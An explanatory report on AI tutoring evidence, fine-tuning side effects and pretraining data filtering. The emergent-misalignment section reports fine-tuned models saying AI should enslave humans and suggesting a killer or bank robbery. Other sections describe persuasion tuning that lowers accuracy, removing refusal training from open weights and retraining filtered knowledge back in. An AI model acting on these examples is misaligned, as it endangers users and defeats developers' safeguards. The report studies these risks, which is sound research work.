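A study of ALEKS, an online maths platform, compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when they were unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of getting the text problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The study wasn't randomised, so some other change that affected only one kind of problem may explain the difference. One of its researchers,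 Rismanchian, told FutureEd that he feared the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

### Testing after the tool is gone

The Turkish experiment would have looked like a great success if it had stopped after the practice period. An evaluation of a tutoring product therefore needs to test students at least twice, once with the tool and once without it, and compare both results with those of students who never had it. The test without the tool should also come late enough to show what students remember. In the Stanford review, the American studies that found lasting gains tested students after three days to one week, so they can't show whether the gains last a school year.

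Students' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. In a trial with 344 English pupils, those who used only a chatbot learned less than those who took notes, but pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

AI help can reduce learning outside schools too. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that AI help made participants less persistent and worse at working without it. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'. If that pattern is common, professions could find it harder to train the people who are supposed to check a model's work.

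### Limits in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts have restricted students' use of generative AI without waiting for better evidence. New York City announced a one-year moratorium from nursery classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). High schools get a few classroom pilots and lessons on thinking critically about AI. Los Angeles went further, restricting use by all students for the 2026–27 school year while the district writes new guidelines, according to Sunil (2026), in *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that software now blocks generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets.

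Both districts had already banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. Those bans didn't last, and New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace the chatbot by May 2023, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recalls in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended the new policy by saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, according to Fox Business' *Mamdani bans generative AI for students until 9th grade*. This is too strong for middle schools, since the Sierra Leone trial covered seventh and eighth grades, and two non-randomised American studies found higher reading scores among sixth-graders using an AI tool. His claim is better supported for younger children, because the Stanford review doesn't describe any study in which pupils below fifth grade clearly used an AI tool themselves.

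A pause is a reasonable response to uncertain evidence when a child can't easily repeat a year of school. But blocking AI on school devices ends supervised use in class, which produced several of the better results, and students can still copy answers from AI on their phones at home. The pause would be more useful if the districts used it to find out what works. New York could choose its high-school pilot classes at random and test their students without AI at the end of the year.

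### Whether better teaching makes other knowledge more dangerous

For students, the risk is that AI teaches too little. For misuse, the worry is that a model could become too good at getting knowledge across to beginners. The argument has five premises:

- Models know more than beginners manage to get out of them.
- Part of that knowledge is lost because the model doesn't find out what the beginner has misunderstood or left out.
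- Models can get better at finding this out.
- The improvement would carry over from schoolwork to other fields, including dangerous ones.
- Some people who want to cause harm fail because they don't understand something a model could explain.

If all five are true, teaching skill multiplies the usefulness of the rest of a model's knowledge. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems that beginners meet in some field, but beginners describe these problems well enough to get the solution only half the time. The model then helps with 30% of their problems. If it could solve 70%, it would help with 35%. If it still solved 60% but learned to ask the right questions, so that beginners got the solution 80% of the time, it would help with 48%. The same improvement in teaching could apply in every other field.

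There is good evidence that models contain more knowledge than beginners get out of them. In both the Oxford medical trial and the study of beginners on computer-based biology tasks, the models often did better alone than people did with them. These gaps suggest how much people could gain from better teaching. If people using the models did as well as the models alone, they would name a relevant condition almost three times as often in the Oxford trial, but would succeed only about 1.4 times as often on the biology test LAB-Bench.

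The evidence on why knowledge gets lost is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models gave poor answers to badly written questions from laboratory beginners. A model that asked for clarification might have avoided this. The Stanford review also describes a trial in which students who were better at prompting AI and checking its output learned more from it. But in the Oxford trial, the larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, so better questions wouldn't necessarily have helped those users choose it.

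It is uncertain how well models can identify a student's misunderstanding on their own. In the most encouraging tutoring experiments, people had done much of this work beforehand. Teachers listed the common mistakes for GPT Tutor, and the Eedi platform supplied LearnLM with the misconception behind each wrong answer.

Two trials in the Stanford review come closer to testing this ability. A Python course for 770 Taiwanese students used signals from their behaviour to choose each student's next exercise, which raised their unaided scores by 0.15 standard deviations. But in a trial with 90 American programming students, a GPT-4o tutor that stepped in when they seemed stuck did no better than one that waited for them to ask.

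Greater general ability doesn't seem to automatically make a model a better tutor. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical summary of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, even though GPT-4 is better at reasoning than GPT-3.5. It attributes this to lessons that rarely needed the extra ability. Difficult laboratory work may need it more often, and both models are now old.

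The idea that skill at teaching would carry over to dangerous fields is conjecture. Teachers have seen the usual mistakes in school algebra many times, whereas someone learning a laboratory technique alone may have a misunderstanding that nobody has written down. Contractor and Reyes's students did learn about CRISPR, but answering a short quiz on how gene editing works is very far from editing genes.

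The premise that a lack of understanding stops people has some support. In Active Site's cloning task, bad planning held beginners back nearly as much as poor bench work did, though none of them was trying to cause harm. The argument is plausible enough to justify testing, but too many of its premises are unproven to treat it as an established risk.

Students and attackers differ in two ways that affect how to measure the risk from AI tutoring. A school wants students to manage without AI, but an attacker can keep using it, so for misuse, performance with the tool usually matters more. What attackers have learned becomes important if they lose access, because they keep that knowledge after a developer closes their account. An attacker also has no use for a tutor that withholds answers, so the dangerous skill would be finding a misunderstanding and correcting it directly.

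A model that asks more questions may also make misuse easier to detect. To find out why someone's experiment failed, it has to ask what they are trying to do, and the replies give automated monitors more to examine than a single vague request would. An attacker can lie, but false details may make the model's advice worse.

### Measuring a model's ability to teach

The LearnLM trial measured teaching almost directly, because expert tutors judged each message the model wrote. They approved 76.4% with at most two characters changed and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They stepped in most often to change the pace, since LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. This is good evidence about the quality of its messages, but the trial didn't test whether LearnLM could discover a pupil's misconception, because it had already been given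 that information.

A safety benchmark can cover education without measuring how well a model teaches. *MENTOR* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,000 education questions with hidden risks, such as a student asking how to get a scar with less pain. It tests whether the model notices the danger and answers safely. OpenAI's six tests of dangerous skills for GPT-Rosalind don't measure teaching either, because they score the model's answers to well-defined problems. A model could become much better at helping a confused beginner without scoring any higher on these tests.

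Trials with real beginners measure teaching ability, because participants have to ask their own questions, but they measure it together with everything else the model can do. To isolate it, researchers could give two groups the same model and the same harmless laboratory task, but set up one group's version to question people about their understanding before it answers. Both versions would have the same biological information, so a difference in success would come from how they taught it. Simulated beginners would be cheaper, but simulated patients did much better than real ones in the Oxford trial, so they might hide the problem the test is meant to find.

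Eedi could run a simpler version on its platform by giving LearnLM the pupil's misconception in half the sessions and having it identify the misconception in the rest. If pupils did equally well either way, that would be the first solid evidence for the most doubtful part of the argument about models' abilities. Developers would then have reason to repeat their trials with beginners after improving a model's tutoring, even if its scores on biology questions hadn't changed.

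## Fine-tuning for one field and its side effects

OpenAI and Google built GPT-Rosalind and LearnLM from their own models, but many other specialised models come from downstream developers, who adapt models built by others. Williams and colleagues put the number of these developers in the thousands, from individuals to multinational companies. When they wrote, the sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 organisations during 2023.

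Hospitals, banks and law firms benefit when downstream developers fine-tune foundation models for their fields, because the companies that build the models lack the staff and specialist knowledge to adapt them to every trade. But Williams and colleagues argue that a downstream developer can also raise risk, either by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. Both can happen by accident, because a skill added for a legitimate purpose may also be useful for causing harm, and even harmless training data can weaken safeguards.

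Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases where a modified model caused harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove the modification was responsible. The evidence for the argument therefore comes mostly from experiments.

### Large gains from cheap methods

An early attempt to measure how much people can add to a finished model is now three years old. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods such as fine-tuning a model to use a search engine, and expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

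Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to reach the improved score by training alone. A gain of 5 means the method improved the score as much as training with five times the computation would have.

| Method | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
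| Fine-tuning to browse the web | over 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on maths | about 0.05% | 200 times as high |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | about 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

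Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Many of the gains are minimums. For example, the first model in the table had a gain of at least 20 because it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train. The published scores don't show how much higher the gain was.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single figure. A gain also applies only to a particular kind of task, as the last row shows, whereas more training tends to improve a model at most things. Today's models already use tools and follow instructions at release, so a downstream developer can't count on the same gains.

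Later evidence is narrower but suggests that large gains are still possible. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on exploit development without training a new base model.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 models, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

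The researchers tried two ways of making open-weight Llama models more persuasive. In the first, they fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, they trained a separate reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. The researchers also compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage.

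| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but less accurate, while ordinary fine-tuning made them more accurate but no more persuasive. Training for persuasion therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but the methods that increased persuasiveness did reduce it.

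The likely reason is that models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. Lying didn't seem to help, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (roughly 6.6 claims) were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0% (roughly 0.9 claims) were inaccurate.

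These results also give a newer estimate of compute-equivalent gain. Among models with the same chat training, every tenfold increase in training computation added 1.83 points of persuasion. The reward model added 2.32 points, which is about the gain expected from 19 times as much training computation, or 11 to 43 times given the uncertainty in the trend. This is in line with the estimates from 2023, though each conversation takes more computation because the model writes 12 replies for every one sent.

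With the reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, their reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. Someone copying the method would need similar data and access to a strong model, so a company that offers fine-tuning could still notice the attempt.

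The effect outside the experiment is harder to predict. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained after a month, which is a lot for one short conversation. But participants were paid to start talking, and perhaps few people would choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot.

### Bad examples in one field, bad behaviour in others

Persuasion training made models more persuasive but less accurate. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In emergent misalignment, training on bad examples in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in other fields. Researchers usually count an answer as misaligned if it expresses a wish to harm or control people, or encourages illegal or unethical acts.

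Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told people that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that someone who was tired of her husband hire a killer. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

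The control experiments rule out some simple explanations. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code didn't produce it either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Both datasets contained the same flaws, but only in the original data did the assistant give flawed code to users who hadn't asked for it. Models trained to accept harmful requests didn't become broadly malicious, and the insecure-code models, which did, usually still refused such requests. A test that only checks whether a model refuses harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

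Bad advice can have a stronger effect than bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. Wrong advice in every field caused broad misalignment, while correct advice caused none. A model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to find.

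Other teams have found the effect in open models. *Thought Crime* (2025) reports it in models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers asked three fine-tuned models 168 questions outside the field they were trained on, repeating each question eight times. Answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after dangerous sports advice.

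### How common the effect is

These percentages depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% figure for GPT-4o came from eight questions the original researchers selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. But after training on reckless medical advice, all 12 did. Some of that difference probably comes from the test, which includes questions about human safety, a subject close to medicine. But the circuit study left out medical questions and still found a rate of 26.8%, which suggests this overlap isn't the whole explanation.

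Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to measure misalignment more rigorously. Their benchmark has 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out questions in the field of the training data and compared each model with its state before fine-tuning. For 12 of their 13 sets of bad training data, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment.

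Researchers found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior can misbehave in very different ways. This matters when a company chooses a test. A bank might care most about deception and a clinic about dangerous advice, but the overall rate doesn't show how often a model does either.

### The explanation from inside the model

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to find out why training it on bad advice about cars affected its advice about money. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

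The researchers then strengthened the feature in the original GPT-4o, which produced malicious answers, and weakened it in the misaligned models, which suppressed such answers. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature can affect the behaviour.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes such advice more likely, including strengthening a character who gives it. That character would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as bank robbery. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise traces the effect to patterns that were in the model before fine-tuning. The explanation also fits the result with requested insecure code, since a teacher who writes flawed code for a class isn't malicious.

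The explanation isn't settled. Domingues and colleagues describe rival accounts, based either on the intent the data implies or on the training process, and note that researchers have tested each on different models and data. The accounts overlap, because the intent behind an answer could determine which character the training strengthens.

### How far good data reverses the effect

Training on good data can quickly suppress emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, brought the rate down to 0.5%.

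However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, further training didn't fully return some kinds of bad behaviour to their original level. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which three common remedies made misbehaviour rarer, but it could still occur in certain contexts, which can include harmless prompts. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions might wrongly conclude that the problem has gone.

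Preventing the problem also works only some of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid misalignment in five of seven cases when training on insecure code by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of the trained skill. They could not do this in any case when training on medical advice, because misalignment appeared on average after only 39% of the training. Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would work even for code. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation. Five of six models then showed almost no misalignment, but the sixth, trained on risky financial advice, still gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

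A commercial medical model wouldn't be trained only on bad advice, so in practice it matters more how many errors a dataset can contain before the model becomes misaligned. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. They warn that smaller shares might also cause harm, and the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%.

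A careless developer could plausibly end up with training data in which 5% of the answers are bad. Doctors in a study by Draelos and colleagues judged 5.0% to 13.5% of public chatbots' medical answers to be unsafe, so a company that trained on such answers without checking them could include about the same share. That is still well below 25%, and an accidental error may not have the same effect as one written to mislead. Almost all the experiments used deliberate errors generated by a language model. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written text instead, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

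### Specialising on correct data

Most companies that specialise a model intend to use correct data. The controls in these experiments suggest that training on correct data rarely causes emergent misalignment, but it can still weaken safeguards. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarises evidence that models can forget some of their safety training when they learn something else, including when developers adapt them to biomedicine, finance or law. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.5% in one class of models.

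The two side effects threaten different people. A model that has forgotten some of its safety training is more likely to help a user who asks for something harmful. A model with emergent misalignment may give dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent question.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on medical models. The researchers gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. Fourteen were medical versions of general open-weight models, and the researchers compared each with its original. Medical training did not significantly improve safety overall.

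The choice of starting model may matter more than the medical training. The median open-weight model complied with 72.8% of the harmful instructions, compared with 23.7% for closed models. Newer and larger open-weight models complied less often than older and smaller ones. A hospital that fine-tunes an old open-weight model therefore starts with a serious safety problem, regardless of the effect of its medical data.

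### Who should be responsible for a modified model

Williams and colleagues consider three policies: putting duties on the original developer, putting them on the modifier, or issuing guidance and leaving the rest to ordinary liability law. The best choice depends largely on where the fine-tuning takes place.

When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer is in a good position to prevent harm. It can examine the training data, test the model before and after fine-tuning, and withdraw access. It can also look for internal warning signs that a customer can't see, such as the toxic persona feature. But it may not understand the customer's field, may store a lot of private data, and may ban useful modifications to protect itself.

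The developer of an open-weight model can do very little once someone has downloaded it. Before release, it can test likely modifications and leave a safety margin, as Davidson and colleagues suggested, by strengthening safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of skill. After release, only the modifier can test the result. But many modifiers are small companies or individuals who know little about how the original model was made, and a regulator couldn't inspect thousands of them.

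Guidance costs little and could prevent many accidents, since honest developers have good reason to check their data and run a short test. Guidance won't stop anyone who wants a dangerous model. Liability law gives careless developers a reason to improve, but only after someone has been harmed and can show that the modification caused the harm.

The European Union places duties on those who modify a model only in exceptional cases. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on 18 July 2025. The guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the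 Commission will generally presume such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls below this threshold and that modifiers above it have duties only for their own modification.

Suppose the original training used $50 million of computation, the estimate for GPT-4 that Davidson and colleagues cite. The threshold is a third of that, or about $16.7 million. A company that fine-tunes the model at 1% of the original cost spends $500,000, about 3% of the threshold. If its method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model performs in that field as if its training had cost $250 million, but only the $500,000 counts toward the threshold.

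Emergent misalignment takes even less computation. If 6,000 training examples contain 500 tokens each, they total 3 million tokens, while Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion. One pass through the examples would use roughly one five-millionth of the computation used in the original training. Any computation threshold low enough to cover this fine-tuning would also cover almost every hobbyist.

The same training can also have different legal consequences depending on who does it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that fine-tuning by the original provider always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's existing duties continue to apply. This rule covers OpenAI's training of GPT-Rosalind, however little computation it took. A customer who did the same training would normally have no provider duties unless the training passed the one-third computation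 threshold.

The high threshold has a good justification: it spares thousands of businesses from paperwork over mostly harmless changes, and there is still little evidence of real damage. Williams and colleagues suggest 10% as a possible point for extra checks, but lowering the threshold to that level would add costs for some companies and still not cover the one in the example.

Their fuller proposal is more promising because it also takes the modification's effects into account. Anyone who modifies an already regulated model would have to register and show that it was still safe enough if they knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. A large gain on tasks in a high-risk field would be one such reason.

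Accidental harm is easy to miss, because a developer who has never tested for a side effect has no reason to suspect one. Regulators could catch much of this harm by requiring anyone who releases a modified version of a highly capable model for use in medicine, biology or security to run a short test before and after the modification. The test would need to cover skill in the field, refusal of harmful requests and answers to innocent questions on other subjects. The original developer could run it automatically for every customer who modifies a model on the developer's own servers.

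## Removing one field of knowledge from a model

Whereas fine-tuning adds skill in one field to a finished model, data filtering tries to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by leaving it out of the material the model first learns from. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists data filtering among five current safeguard practices. It matters most for open-weight models, because people who download one can remove any separate filter on its answers and can often undo its refusal training, which does not remove the knowledge itself.

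### How filtering works

The developer builds a classifier that scores how likely each document is to cover the dangerous subject, then excludes every document above a chosen score from pretraining, the first stage of training. To measure the effect, researchers train one model on the filtered data and an otherwise identical one on the unfiltered data. The model trained on filtered data should do worse on the removed subject and equally well on everything else.

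The threshold score determines how many dangerous documents get through and how many useful ones the model loses. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million documents are dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| High (catches 80% of dangerous ones, wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest) | 200 | 999 |
| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 2%) | 20 | 19,980 |

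Removing another 180 dangerous documents also removes about 19,000 harmless ones. That is about 2% of the collection, but the mistakes won't be spread evenly, because a classifier is most likely to confuse closely related subjects. If 50,000 of the million documents were on ordinary biology and nearly all the mistakes were among them, the model would lose about 40% of its harmless biology documents.

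Documents that a filter misses matter because a model can learn from small amounts of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

### Two experiments with language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. They had another model compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 relevant documents, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. This flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training.

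The stricter filter removed everything it flagged. The milder one also ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage of training, which cleared nearly half of them and reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. To measure knowledge better, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general abilities showed little or no loss.

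The test of harmless biology behind that last result covered school and college topics but left out virology and medical genetics, because both overlap with the risk test. Those are the legitimate fields closest to the removed text, so the model could have lost useful knowledge of them without the test detecting it.

The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a model that can search the web can look up some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search without AI, which limits how much the model adds to the risk. However, the model may be able to explain a paper that the person can find but can't understand.

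Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They compared six kinds of classifier on test documents written by a language model. The most accurate was a large model following written instructions, but it cost too much to run on all the training data, so they used a smaller fine-tuned model that was nearly as accurate.

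The researchers also had the large model check what the small one flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to make them do worse. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to compare classifiers. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data and test it, as well as measure how well the filter sorts test documents.

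With the best filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in other subjects at that threshold. When they filtered too aggressively, the main side effect was worse performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, which fits the invented example. The unfiltered model scored close to guessing, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model that knew the subject well would lose from filtering. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter had removed.

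### Removing viruses from protein models

Filtering is also common in specialised biological models, many of which are open-weight. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested it for the UK's AI Security Institute and several partners in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns from sequences of protein building blocks, much as an ordinary language model learns from words. The researchers trained models of the widely used ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

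A public database already labels which proteins are viral, so no classifier was needed to identify them. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and close relatives. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. Their score was the correlation between their rankings and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect. The table shows how much this score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

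| Proteins tested | Trained on everything | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

Making the filtered models larger improved their performance on viral proteins by only about a third of the usual amount, and on other proteins by almost the full amount. Filtering therefore had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because people worry about those most.

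The average loss combines very different results for different virus families. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so there was more skill for filtering to remove there than in families the models would have learned poorly anyway. A developer who cares about a particular virus has to test the model on that virus separately.

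Broader filtering brought diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter models, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but caused only about 1.6 times as much loss on viral proteins. The loss was mostly limited to the families the researchers had removed.

Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost skill at modest cost, though the cost rose with model size. This fits with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering lasts much longer than other safeguards but wrote that the retraining it withstood was not very large in absolute terms. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. The recovery of the lost skill weakens that justification when the removed data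 is easy to get.

Actively suppressing knowledge during pretraining, as well as filtering it out, may make its removal more durable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used this approach in *DETER* to make medical knowledge harder to relearn.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Nobody yet has a way to estimate how much risk falls when these scores drop.

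### Subjects are easier to separate than uses

Filtering worked selectively in all three studies, but only by subject. A vaccine researcher needs a model that understands viral proteins as much as an attacker does, and filtering removes that skill for both. In the protein study, the models stayed good at non-viral proteins, but that doesn't mean they stayed useful to people who study viruses for good reasons.

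Fields that share underlying knowledge can be hard to separate. Rathi and Radford tested this by trying to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens from the training data, so they could remove a medical sentence and keep the rest of the document. For the same loss of medical skill, this reduced the model's skill in biology less than removing whole documents did.

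The largest model trained with token filtering, which had 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its performance fell slightly in biology and didn't fall in other sciences. An unfiltered model could have reached the same level on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Filtering whole documents instead of tokens raised that fraction to about one-thirtieth.

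The protein study also has signs of shared knowledge. In the two largest model sizes, filtering hurt predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of how they affect a protein's stability. This is probably because stability depends on chemistry common to all proteins, so a model can learn much of it from non-viral ones. If a dangerous skill depends mostly on such general knowledge, a developer can't remove the skill without removing that knowledge too.

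Classifiers look for text about a dangerous subject, but Rathi and Radford point out that some text may build the dangerous skill without mentioning the subject. They therefore consider dual-use information hard to filter well.

A developer that keeps its weights private can avoid part of this problem by offering the filtered model to everyone and a full one to users it has vetted. An attacker who jailbroke the public model would then gain much less than one who jailbroke Anthropic's Fable, which is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos. Rathi and Radford found that most of filtering's effect comes early in training, so the developer could add the removed material back later without starting again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which vetted users get the filtered model plus a database it can consult. This would make the model's ability to use information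 in the prompt an advantage.

### Whether it could work for software security

There seems to be no published experiment that removes software security from a language model's training data and then measures its skill at hacking. The closest evidence comes from *RedSage* (2026), which selected security text from a large web collection to train a model for security work. A developer could presumably use similar methods to find such text and leave it out, though the sorting would need care, since a word like "virus" is used in both biology and computing. *RedSage* doesn't show that leaving the text out would make a model worse at attacks.

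Filtering will probably work less well for cybersecurity than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. Attack techniques partly fit this description, because many are recorded in specialist write-ups. But finding a new flaw mostly requires understanding what a program does, which a model learns from ordinary code. Claude Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody had known about, so a filter would have had no documents describing them to remove.

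A model can also gain the skill after pretraining, as Z.ai's later training of GLM-5.3 showed. A developer would therefore have to leave out practice on security tasks as well as the security documents, and someone with the weights could still train the skill back in. Defenders would also lose a tool they use to find and fix flaws.

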